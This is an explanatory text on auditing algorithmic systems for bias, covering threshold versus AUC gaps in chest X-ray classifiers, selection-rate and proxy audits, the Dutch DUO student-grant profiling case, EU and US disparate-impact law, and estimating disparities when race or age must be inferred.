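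Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, found no such link. They built disease classifiers on different layers of RAD-DINO and tested them on MIMIC-CXR. The early layers encoded race most weakly, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.88 compared with about 0.95 for the late layers, but they produced the largest performance differences between groups. The study compared only four combinations of layers from one model, so it can't establish a general pattern, but it shows that weaker encoding doesn't guarantee equal performance.

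### One threshold for everybody

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the papers define the gap differently. Yang and colleagues compared error rates at a decision threshold, while Gupta and colleagues compared the AUC for disease within each group. A classifier can have equal AUCs across groups but very unequal error rates.

Suppose the degree classifier's scores follow bell curves, with a shared threshold that gives a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both age groups. Now raise every younger person's score by 0.3 standard deviations and lower every older person's by the same amount:

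| | Under 40 | 40 or over |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for degree within the age group | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| True positive rate at the shared threshold | 87% | 71% |
| False positive rate at the shared threshold | 29% | 13% |

The order of the scores within each age group hasn't changed, so each group's AUC hasn't either. But the shared threshold is now too low for the younger group and too high for the older one.

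In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in most of the chest X-ray classifiers they tested. They combined nine public image models with 13 findings to get 117 classifiers, each with one threshold for all patients. In MIMIC-CXR, no classifier showed a significant difference in AUC between racial groups, but 107 showed a significant difference in false positive rate. The median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 percentage points. In CheXpert, again no classifier differed significantly in AUC, but 54 did in false positive rate, and the median gap was six points.

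Differences between men and women were also mostly in the error rates. In MIMIC-CXR, the sex with fewer false positives also had fewer true positives in 102 of the 117 classifiers, as expected if one sex's scores are higher overall. By contrast, 64 classifiers ranked patients significantly better in some age groups than in others, even within single hospitals, and no change of threshold could fix this.

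When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from different hospitals, 40 of the 117 classifiers appeared to rank some racial groups better than others. This was misleading because the racial mix differed between the hospitals, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races.

The absence of significant differences in AUC doesn't mean that the groups were equal. In MIMIC-CXR, a difference typically had to exceed 0.082 to count as significant, even before correcting for the number of tests, and the median observed difference was 0.060. Glocker and colleagues found an AUC for pleural effusion of 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for White patients, a gap that would have been far too small to count as significant here. But their margins of error don't appear to account for several scans coming from the same patient. Lotfinia and colleagues found that ignoring repeat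 scans made about half of their tests of false positive rates look significant even when they assigned race to patients at random.

A threshold difference can arise because the model uses the attribute. In the invented example, the classifier uses age directly by adding points for being under 40. This doesn't change the AUCs within the age groups, but it does change the result of the direct transfer test. Among people with the same degree status, the scores now predict "under 40" with an AUC of 0.66 instead of 0.50. A threshold difference can also arise when the model doesn't use the attribute, for example if one group's disease is milder or its X-rays come from a different kind of machine.

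Sorting the results by the kind of gap removes most of the disagreement.

| Study | How encoding varied | Kind of gap | What happened to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Different training settings | Error rates at a threshold | Larger with stronger encoding |
| Brown and colleagues, effusion | Second output for age | Error rates across ages | Larger with stronger encoding, except on balanced data |
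| Askari and Golnari | Linear erasure | Error rates at a threshold | Smaller for most age groups after erasure |
| Kim and colleagues | Linear removal | AUC within groups | No clear change |
| Gupta and colleagues | Different layers | AUC within groups | No consistent link |

Yang and colleagues and Lotfinia and colleagues both measured error rates on MIMIC-CXR, and their results still conflict. If stronger encoding of race widens the racial gap in error rates, models that encode race to different degrees should have different gaps. But in Lotfinia and colleagues' experiments, the median racial gap in false positive rates, averaged over the two hospitals, was about nine points for both the public image models and an untrained one. It was nine points after training on reports with demographic terms removed, and ten after training on reports that stated each patient's race, sex and age group.

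Lotfinia and colleagues didn't measure how strongly these models encoded race, so the encoding may have varied less than expected. They also trained only the final layer for each disease, whereas Yang and colleagues trained whole networks, which have more freedom to develop a shortcut. Shortcut testing could help settle the matter if the tester recorded the error rates at a shared threshold and the AUC within each racial group as the encoding of race varied.

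## Auditing decisions made without the protected attribute

Suppose an employer interviews every applicant whom the degree classifier labels a graduate. Older applicants could lose out even if the employer never collects ages and a tester has shown that the classifier makes no separate use of age. Age is a *protected attribute* in employment, meaning a trait on which the law restricts unequal treatment, so an auditor who knows the applicants' ages should also compare the decisions for older and younger applicants.

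### Comparing selection rates

The simplest audit compares the share of each group that the employer selects. In the invented population, the employer selects 56% of people under 40 and 38% of those aged 40 or over, because age and degrees are correlated. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.68. Under the *four-fifths rule*, from 1970s US guidelines on employee selection, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of a harmful disparity. US agencies wrote the rule for race, sex and ethnic group, not age, so it is only a benchmark here.

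With 500 people in each group, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.59 to 0.78, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 50 in each group, it would run from 0.44 to 1.04, and the same ratio would be weak evidence.

A more accurate classifier would do worse on this test. A perfect one would select 60% of the younger people and 30% of the older ones, a ratio of 0.5, while selecting people at random would give a ratio of about 1. So an auditor can't tell from selection rates alone whether a system misjudges older applicants or correctly detects a qualification that fewer of them have.

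### Comparing people with the same degree status

The auditor tells these apart by comparing graduates with graduates and non-graduates with non-graduates. The table shows both comparisons for the original classifier and for the version that favours mentions of student loans.

| Share selected | Original: under 40 | Original: 40 or over | Student loans: under 40 | Student loans: 40 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
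| Everyone | 56% | 38% | 62% | 32% |
| Graduates | 80% | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| Non-graduates | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The gap disappears for the original classifier because both age groups have the same error rates in the example. The student-loan classifier selects older graduates only two-thirds as often as younger ones, which the correlation between age and degrees can't explain.

Selection rates show how the decisions affect each group. The conditional comparison shows whether the system treats equally qualified people alike, where "qualified" means whatever the developer chose to predict. If only the selection rates differ, the developer's choice of what to predict needs to be justified. For example, if the system predicts whether applicants have a degree, the employer has to explain why the job needs one.

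The opposite can also happen. The bank in the earlier mortgage example would pass the four-fifths rule because it selected equal shares of both age groups, but it would fail the conditional comparison because its false positive rates were unequal.

An auditor can also hide a real age gap by holding too much constant, for example by comparing only people with the same graduation year.

### When the data make a disparity possible

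Sometimes an auditor has the applicants' data but no access to the system that makes the decisions. For this situation, *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) proves a link between selection rates and leakage. It measures leakage by the *balanced error*, the average of the two groups' error rates when someone guesses the protected attribute. Random guessing gives 0.5.

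Reading "degree" as "under 40" is wrong for 44% of the younger people and 38% of the older ones, which averages to a balanced error of 0.41. For a yes-or-no output, the balanced error is always one minus the AUC, which was 0.59.

Let β be the share of the disadvantaged group that a system selects. To have a ratio of 0.8 or less, the system must select at least 1.25β of the other group, a gap of at least β/4. The balanced error is 0.5 minus half the gap, so the disparity requires

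balanced error ≤ 0.5 - β/8

With β at 0.38, the threshold is 0.4525. The classifier's 0.41 is below it, which agrees with the ratio of 0.68.

The converse also holds. If someone can guess age from the applicants' data with an error below the threshold, an employer could select applicants using those guesses and produce the disparity. The disparity is therefore possible exactly when the data predict the protected attribute well enough for the given selection rate.

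To certify a dataset, the auditor trains the best possible age predictor on all the inputs and compares its balanced error with the threshold calculated from the lowest plausible value of β. If the error exceeds the threshold, no system restricted to those inputs can break the four-fifths rule at that selection rate or higher. An error below the threshold shows only that a disparity is possible, so an auditor who can obtain the actual decisions should still compare the selection rates.

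Feldman and colleagues tried this on data about credit, income and a firefighters' promotion exam. No dataset that passed led to a ratio far below 0.8, though a few led to ratios slightly below it. The guarantee depends on the age predictor being as good as possible, since a weak predictor can make unsafe data look safe.

The test is least useful for rare decisions. Suppose an employer hires 2% of younger applicants and 1% of older ones. The ratio of the two rates is 0.5, but the hiring decisions predict age with a balanced error of 0.495, barely better than guessing. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves that a system that selects almost nobody can have any degree of disparity with a balanced error close to 0.5. So when decisions are rare, very low leakage is not evidence that the ratio is close to 1.

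### Looking for proxies among the inputs

An auditor who finds a disparity will want to know which inputs cause it. Wang and Singh (2023), in *Mitigating demographic bias of machine learning models on social media*, define a *sensitive feature proxy* as a set of training inputs highly correlated with a sensitive attribute that is missing from the data. They measure how much the proxy and the attribute overlap. In two case studies on Twitter posts, they found biased predictions even though the models had no demographic inputs.

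For CVs, the auditor could measure how well each input predicts age, then repeat the test on combinations, because several weak proxies can make a strong one. But a strong correlation with age doesn't show which group an input harms, because that depends on whether the system rewards or penalises that input. In one well-documented case, an input correlated with the protected attribute reduced the disparity.

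### The Dutch student-grant checks

DUO, the Dutch agency for student finance, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it looked for students who falsely claimed to have moved out. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes its risk profile, a simple set of rules that gave each student a score from 0 to 180. Students scored higher if they were in vocational education, were younger or lived closer to their parents. Staff then went through the students in order of score and chose whom to investigate.

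DUO had no data on students' origins, so Statistics Netherlands supplied group totals for an audit. The results are in Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report to the Dutch parliament. It counts students as having a non-European migration background if they or a parent were born outside Europe. These are the figures for 2014:

| Stage | Students | Share with a non-European background |
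|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Rated high risk by the profile | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Selected for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Found to have misused the grant | 1,240 | 86.3% |

The profile rated students with a non-European background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Two of its inputs, education level and distance from parents, explain the difference. Students with a non-European background made up 63.3% of students at the lowest vocational levels but 13.2% at university, and they more often lived close to their parents. Age partly offset these effects, because these students were older on average and the profile gave older students lower scores.

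The disparity increased most after the algorithm had scored the students, so an audit of the scores alone would have missed most of it. Among students rated high risk, staff selected those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. The work instructions may have contributed, for example by excluding student houses from home visits, but the audit didn't investigate the cause.

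Over the whole process, DUO checked about 3.2% of students with a non-European background and 0.5% of those of Dutch origin. If *not* being checked is the favourable outcome, the ratio is 0.97, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. Whether DUO checked a student also predicts that student's background poorly, with an AUC of 0.51. For a rare burden like this, the auditor should compare how often each group bears it.

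Missing data can also hide a disparity. In 2019, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating. But the profile gave no rating to students whose parents' address was unknown, and about 71% of those students had a non-European background. Among students with a rating, the profile rated 48% of those with a non-European background high-risk, compared with 34% of everyone else.

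The audit couldn't compare students who were equally honest, because DUO knew only about those it had checked, and its random sample was too small to show how common misuse was in each group. The figures in the table imply that DUO found misuse by about 60% of the checked students with a non-European background and 16% of the other checked students. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of cases in the first group mainly to excessive checking, which can explain the number of cases but not the higher rate per check. The higher rate could reflect a real difference in misuse, differences in how staff chose students, or bias in the home visits, and the data aren't enough to tell these apart.

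### What the Dutch case cost

According to DataGuidance, a legal news service, the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had based its criteria on "experience and common sense", without objective justification. The minister of education told the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament, that in October 2024 a court in Overijssel had excluded the evidence against one student because DUO had obtained it through indirect discrimination. The government then decided to reverse all the fines and repayments resulting from the profile. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) argues that the profiling discriminated by both race and socio-economic status.

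DUO had selected almost 25,000 students for home visits, and in a letter of April 2026 the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science (2026) accepted that the state is liable for the harm. The ministry plans to offer €500 to students who only had a visit and €2,000 plus interest to those who also had to pay a fine or return money. It expects to spend €80 million, about half of it on administration. Students who did break the rules can also get compensation, because DUO's evidence against them was unlawful.

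### Advertising audiences without age or gender

DUO's profile had three inputs, so an auditor could examine each one. Facebook's advertising system uses far more. Advertisers could upload a list of people to its Lookalike Audiences tool, which would find similar users. In 2019, to settle a housing discrimination lawsuit, Facebook agreed to offer a restricted version of the tool for housing, credit and job adverts. This version, Special Ad Audiences, ignored users' age, gender, postcode and several other profile fields.

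Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether the restriction made a difference. They took lists of 10,000 people from public voter records, choosing the mix of genders or ages, and had both tools build an audience from each list. Then they targeted both audiences with the same advert for a search engine and recorded who received it.

When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the advert through the ordinary tool and 91.2% of those who saw it through the restricted one. Results for age were similar. Lists of people aged 18 to 24 produced audiences with an average age of 21.9 with either tool, while lists of people aged 65 or over produced averages between 57 and 63. In a more realistic test, Sapiezynski and colleagues used a list of Facebook employees, as an employer might when looking for similar recruits.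 The restricted tool's audience was mainly men aged 25 to 34.

These results show that online behaviour was enough to replace the missing fields, but not that the tool added a bias of its own. The tool looked for people who resembled those on the list, and when everyone on the list is a woman, that resemblance is itself a near-perfect proxy for gender. Sapiezynski and colleagues don't accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement, and consider the outcome a natural result of how such systems work.

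Some of the skew also arose later, when Facebook decided which members of an audience would see an advert. With the ordinary tool, about 70% of viewers were men even when the list had equal numbers of men and women. When two job adverts were sent to the same balanced audience, the one for work in artificial intelligence was shown mostly to young men and the one for supermarket work mostly to middle-aged women. As with DUO, the auditor has to examine the process through to its final outcome.

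### Justification in EU law

Under EU law, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is *indirect discrimination* unless the rule has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. A disparity alone therefore doesn't decide a legal case. Holstege and colleagues cite a 2012 ruling in which the EU Court of Justice found that Spanish pension rules were indirectly discriminatory. The rules treated part-time workers worse, and more than 80% of part-time workers in Spain were women.

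The employer with the degree classifier could probably name a legitimate aim, such as hiring people with the right knowledge. It would have more trouble showing that the classifier is necessary, because it could ask applicants whether they have a degree instead of guessing and turning away a fifth of the graduates. Asking would widen the age gap, however, since the selection rates would then be 60% and 30%. A test of the skills the job requires might be more relevant and do less harm to older applicants.

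EU law is more lenient about age than about most other protected attributes. The Employment Equality Directive of 2000, which covers age only at work, lets member states permit even direct differences in treatment by age if they are objectively justified.

In the Dutch case, the minister conceded in a letter published by DUO that the indirect discrimination had no justification. Catching fraud is a legitimate aim, so the weakness lay in the choice of criteria, which DUO had never properly tested. A valid random sample might have shown whether the criteria predicted misuse, but not whether they were necessary.

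### Justification in US law

The US counterpart is *disparate impact*, which the Supreme Court established in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The Court ruled against a company that required high-school diplomas and intelligence tests, both correlated with race. Under Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination by race, sex, religion and national origin, an employer can defend such a requirement by showing that it is related to the job and a business necessity. The applicant can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

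A separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, protects people aged 40 and over. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under it in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), but the employer's defence is easier because it need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if a less harmful alternative existed. A degree requirement might well pass that test for a job that uses the knowledge the degree provides. Two federal appeals courts have held that only employees, not job applicants, can bring disparate-impact claims under the Act.

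Courts may soon have to apply these rules to screening software. In May 2025, a federal judge in California gave job applicants aged 40 and over preliminary permission to sue together in *Mobley v. Workday*. They allege that Workday's screening software disadvantages older people, which the company denies.

An employer can't always avoid liability by correcting the disparity. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, distinguish unequal outcomes from formally different treatment, and note that one way to equalise outcomes is to deliberately treat the groups differently. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a city had unlawfully discriminated by discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of a racial disparity. The age discrimination statute is an exception because it lets employers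 favour older workers over younger ones.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

US agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases. An executive order of April 2025 directed them to give low priority to enforcing all laws "to the extent they include disparate-impact liability", according to *DOJ Drops Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI*, by the law firm Thompson Coburn. In December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. It will no longer investigate such claims under Title VI, according to *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues, 2025). The US Department of Transportation has since made the same change.

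This matters a great deal for Title VI, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue over disparate impact under that law. People harmed by a neutral-looking rule therefore depend on the agencies. In employment, rejected applicants can still sue, because an executive order can't repeal Title VII or the age statute, but they can expect less help from the federal government.

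The government's position on proxies isn't entirely consistent. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* points out that in July 2025 the attorney general advised federally funded organisations to evaluate the racial impact of neutral-looking criteria. To follow this advice, an organisation would have to run much the same comparison of selection rates.

### Should a predictive proxy be allowed?

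The strongest reason to allow a proxy is that banning it can hurt the people the ban is meant to protect. Suppose the employer stops using the degree classifier and picks the same number of applicants, 470, at random. Older people would get about 235 interviews instead of 190. But an older graduate's chance of an interview would fall from 80% to 47%, and the employer would interview about 212 graduates instead of 360. If the job really needs a degree, most of the extra interviews for older people would go to applicants who can't do the job. Banning every input correlated with a protected attribute would also rule out most useful predictions.

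Another objection, made by Attorney General Pamela Bondi, is that disparate-impact liability has undermined the principle of equal treatment under the law (quoted in Ashworth, 2025, *Sneak Preview*). On this view, a rule that treats equally qualified people alike is fair even if groups end up with different results.

That argument relies on the target being worth predicting. A system can be very good at identifying graduates for a job that doesn't require a degree, and so exclude older people for no good reason. *Griggs* was about such requirements. The system can also influence its own labels. If an agency mostly checks one group, most of the fraud it records will be in that group, and a model trained on those records will recommend more checks of that group.

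A predictive proxy also burdens people who have done nothing wrong. In 2014, students with a non-European background were three times as likely as those of Dutch origin to get a home visit that found no misuse. In a 2026 report, the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism, said the government should stop profiling and instead check people at random or check everyone, according to Cursor's *State Commission*. If an agency insists on profiling, it should first show that this is necessary and proportionate, and test whether it discriminates. DUO is building a new selection system, which independent reviewers will assess before use.

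The commission prefers random checks, although they would probably catch fewer offenders per visit. Agencies need some random checks even if they keep a profile, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the profile works. A proxy is much easier to justify when its user can show, with labels the system didn't help create, that it predicts something the decision requires and that no less harmful method does so about as well. DUO couldn't show this after using its profile for 11 years.

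## Auditing when the protected attribute must itself be guessed

An auditor who compares selection rates by age needs to know people's ages, but many organisations don't record the trait being audited, sometimes because the law forbids it. US lenders generally may not ask about race when someone applies for a credit card or car loan, although they must for a mortgage. Auditors then guess the trait from whatever other data they have, so the audit depends on the same kind of correlation it is supposed to investigate.

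### How auditors guess a trait

The best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from a surname and an address. It starts with the share of people with that surname who belong to each racial group, which the US Census Bureau publishes for names that occur at least 100 times. It multiplies each share by the fraction of the whole group that lives in the person's neighbourhood, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

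Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White. A neighbourhood is home to three in every 100,000 Black Americans and one in every 100,000 White Americans. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White, so a resident with this surname has a 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6) = 67% chance of being Black.

The calculation is right only if surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, point out that this condition often fails, for example because relatives who share a surname live near each other. Wang and Singh also note that the method can misclassify women who marry outside their ethnic group.

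Few countries publish tables of surnames by ethnic group. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, start instead from lists of typical names, which a language model can write, and correct them using data on where each group lives. The correction matters for names such as "Lee", which is on their list of Asian surnames even though most Florida voters called Lee are White or Black. The method also worked for predicting religious sect on Lebanon's voter register.

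Auditors guess other traits in simpler ways. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) reports that LinkedIn infers age from graduation dates and gender from first names, and that Airbnb has people judge users' race from names and photographs.

These guesses can have legal consequences. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in a case over car loans against Ally Bank, which settled for $98 million in 2013. Republican congressional staff called the method "junk science". Xin and colleagues report that Colorado's draft rules for testing insurers and guidance from New York's insurance regulator also allow the use of inferred race.

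### Assigning groups or using probabilities

An auditor can assign each person to the most likely group. Some auditors set a stricter cut-off, such as 80%, and leave out everyone whose race is less certain. An auditor can instead keep the probabilities and count the person in the example as 0.67 of a Black applicant and 0.33 of a White one.

Assigning each person to a single group distorts even simple totals. When Chasalow and colleagues assigned each Florida voter their most likely race, they overestimated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points. Averaging the probabilities instead underestimated it by 1.4 points. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) describes LinkedIn's system, which uses probabilities partly on principle, to avoid putting individual members in racial categories.

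But even a method that counts the groups correctly can misjudge how differently a lender treats them.

### Two audits with the same tool

Suppose the 1,000 people in the invented population apply for a loan and the auditor doesn't know their ages. The auditor runs the degree classifier on them and treats a prediction of "degree" as a sign of being under 40. Consider two possible lenders. One approves 70% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates, whatever their age. The other approves 70% of people under 40 and 40% of older people, whatever their education.

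| | Approval depends on degree | Approval depends on age |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, under 40 | 58% | 70% |
| Approved, 40 or over | 49% | 40% |
| **True age gap** | **9 points** | **30 points** |
| Approved, labelled "degree" | 63.0% | 57.9% |
| Approved, labelled "no degree" | 45.1% | 52.5% |
| **Gap the auditor reports** | **17.9 points** | **5.4 points** |
| Gap the auditor reports using probabilities | 3.2 points | 1.0 point |

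The auditor reports twice the actual gap at the lender that ignores age but barely detects the gap at the lender that openly discriminates, so someone who saw only the two audits would investigate the wrong lender.

Weighting people by their probability of being in each age group doesn't help here. Someone labelled "degree" has a 60% chance of being under 40 and someone labelled "no degree" has a 42% chance, so people with either label count partly towards both groups, and the groups' estimated approval rates end up close together.

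### What decides the direction of the error

Two differences determine the result. Let *v* be the difference in approval between people labelled "degree" and "no degree" *within the same age group*, and let *d* be the difference between younger and older people *with the same label*. If *v* is the same in both age groups, then, to a close approximation,

true gap = d + 0.18 × v

reported gap = v + 0.18 × d

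The 0.18 is the difference between the shares of younger and older people labelled "degree" (56% and 38%). The auditor therefore overstates the gap when *v* is larger than *d*, and understates it when *v* is positive but smaller than *d*. When approval depends on degree, *v* is about 17 points and *d* about 6, because the classifier's label still helps predict true degree status among people of the same age. When approval depends on age, *v* is zero and *d* is 30.

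The auditor can even get the direction of the gap wrong. If *d* is 30 points but the lender slightly prefers non-graduates, so that *v* is -10, the true gap is 28 points in favour of younger people, but the auditor would report about 5 points in favour of older people.

If *v* is zero, misclassification can only shrink the gap. In Chasalow and colleagues' formula for this case, the gap shrinks in proportion to the total misclassification rate. Here, 40% of the people labelled "degree" are 40 or over, and 42% of those labelled "no degree" are under 40. These add up to 82%, so 18% of the 30-point gap remains.

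An auditor who is sure that *v* is zero can divide 5.4 by 0.18 to recover the 30 points. But the same correction applied to the other lender would turn 17.9 points into 99, when the truth is 9. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) proposes a more sophisticated correction, BIRDiE, which needs a similar assumption that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. That is more plausible for surnames than for predicted degrees, since few lenders care about an applicant's name. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) suggests estimating race from surname alone when address affects approval in ways the model doesn't capture, which is less precise but avoids that problem.

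The probability-based estimate requires the opposite assumption, that *d* is zero. If the auditor knew applicants' true degree status and used probabilities based on it, the result for the first lender would be exactly 9 points, because that lender treats younger and older people with the same status alike. For the second lender, it would be about 3 points instead of 30. The auditor cannot tell from the data which assumption is right.

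### Mortgages, car insurance and adverts

In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) derived the general version of this result to explain why BISG seemed to exaggerate racial gaps in lending. They tested it on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had reported their race. The data contained no surnames, so they guessed race from the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract, a small neighbourhood.

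Assigning people to groups exaggerated the gap in approval rates between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and a stricter cut-off tended to exaggerate it more. With a cut-off of 90%, 63% of applicants were unclassified. The Black and Hispanic applicants who were classified lived mostly among members of their own group, in tracts that tended to be poorer, and lenders approved them less often than Black and Hispanic applicants elsewhere.

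Using probabilities understated the gap instead, because most people lived in tracts where lenders approved White applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. The true gap lay between the two estimates, as it does for the lender that looks at degrees (9 points, between 3.2 and 17.9). This isn't so for the lender that looks at age, so an auditor can't assume that the true gap lies between the two estimates.

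Xin and colleagues guessed the race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters from their names and addresses, and made errors in both directions. Of the people they labelled Black, 74% had described themselves as Black on the voter register. Of the voters who had described themselves as Black, they labelled only 65% correctly and almost a third as White. They then matched each voter with the average monthly car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postcode.

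| Extra premium compared with White voters | Self-reported race | Effect of mislabelling alone | Guessed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |

For the middle column, Xin and colleagues gave everybody the average premium for their self-reported race, which sets *v* to zero, and every gap shrank. Without this averaging, the estimated gap for Black voters was larger than the true one, because both the premiums and the errors in guessing race depended on the neighbourhood. The estimate was still too large after controlling for age, sex, and local income, poverty and unemployment ($2.27 instead of $1.74). But these premiums vary only by postcode, age and sex, so address has an unusually large influence on both the guess and the outcome. With real premiums, which also depend on things like driving history,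 the errors in the estimated gaps might be smaller or go the other way.

Adverts pose a different problem because platforms tell outside auditors only how many people in each targeted group saw an advert. Auditors often run two adverts to the same audience at the same time and compare who receives them. Imana and colleagues show that when auditors guess the audience's race, their errors shrink the measured difference between the adverts, so they can miss a real one. They propose a correction based on error rates measured in data where race is known. In simulations, the corrected test detected differences that the ordinary test missed, especially when the differences or the samples were small. The correction may work less well if delivery also depends on address, because error rates among the people who see an advert may then differ from those in the whole audience.

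### A range instead of a single number

In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) ask which gaps are compatible with the data if the auditor assumes nothing about *v* or *d*. Counting is enough to find them. At the lender that looks at degrees, 470 applicants have the label "degree". The auditor knows from the statistics that 280 of them are under 40 and that the lender approved 296, but not how many of those approved are under 40. The approved applicants could be all 280 younger people and 16 older ones, or all 190 older people and 106 younger ones.

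Repeating this for the other label and adding the results gives a range from -65 to +93 points. For the lender that looks at age, the range is -77 to +87. Both ranges contain the true gap, but neither shows which age group is worse off, and data on more applicants wouldn't narrow them.

With an accurate enough proxy, an auditor can establish that approval rates differ between age groups. Suppose the auditor guesses the age group correctly for 95% of the people in each of two groups of 500, and finds approval rates of 70% and 40%. The true gap must then be between 20 and 40 percentage points.

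Kallus and colleagues tried their method on about 15,000 mortgage applications, using county and income as proxies for race. The ranges of possible disparity were all wide and included zero. They also studied a formula for dosing warfarin, this time using genetic variants closely related to both race and the right dose. These variants were enough to show that the formula was less likely to identify Asian patients who needed a high dose, but the range for White patients compared with Black patients still included zero.

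The ranges are reliable only if the link between proxy and trait is the same among the applicants as in the data used to measure it. If an auditor estimates that link from census data but mortgage applicants differ from their neighbours, the true gap could lie outside the range.

### Getting the real trait for some people

A small random sample with true labels is often more useful than guessed labels for everyone. If the auditor learned the real ages of 1,500 applicants like those in the example, the margin of error on the age gap would be about five points. Even 200 real ages would give a margin of 13 or 14 points, which is small enough to show that the lender with a true gap of 30 points has a far larger gap than the 5 points estimated from guessed ages.

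A sample can also improve the guesses for everybody else. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) describes a test with 150,000 voters in which the researchers knew the race of only 1,500. They used those 1,500 to check how outcomes varied with race and with the proxy, which an auditor needs to know to set upper and lower limits on the true gap. A random sample is hard to get because people who fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer.

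Linking the decisions to official records avoids that problem. Because Statistics Netherlands released only group totals for the Dutch student-grant audit, neither the agency nor the auditor learned any individual's background. Linking works only where the state holds reliable records of the trait. France, for example, doesn't collect statistics on race.

Where no such records exist, a trusted third party can collect people's own answers about the trait, combine them with an organisation's decisions and return only the comparison. Xin and colleagues, citing work by the British government, recommend this as more transparent than guessing and often more reliable. People may be more willing to answer because the organisation never sees their answers, but those who decline can still bias the result.

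If none of these is possible, the auditor should report the range along with any single estimate, and say which assumption the estimate depends on.

### Rules on collecting the data

Many audits need special-category data such as ethnicity or religion, which the GDPR makes hard to record. Guessing these traits instead is unlikely to avoid the restriction, given the EU Court of Justice's broad rulings on inferred traits. Age and gender are not special-category data, so an employer can record them from applicants for an audit under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

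The EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception. Article 10(5) lets the provider of a *high-risk* system, a category that includes recruitment software, process special-category data if this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the conditions into a checklist. Among other things, the provider must be able to:

- explain why anonymised or synthetic data would not have been enough
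- log who has had access to the data
- delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
- document why the processing was strictly necessary

*It's complicated* (2025) points out that the article gives providers a right as well as duties, and is meant to ease the conflict between data protection and removing bias. Holstege and colleagues are less confident, because it is still uncertain how the exception fits with the GDPR. The exception was also narrow: an employer that buys recruitment software is not usually its provider, and so could not rely on Article 10(5) to check its own decisions.

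The EU has since amended the Act. Parliament approved the changes in June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the Council gave its final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, would have extended the exception to organisations that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk. An organisation in either position should check whether the final wording covers it before collecting any data.

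### Is it better not to know?

The privacy objection is that an organisation holding a list of people's ethnicity or religion might misuse it, lose it in a data breach or have to surrender it to a hostile government. Congress restricted lenders' collection of demographic data out of a related worry, because a lender who doesn't know an applicant's race can't easily discriminate on purpose.

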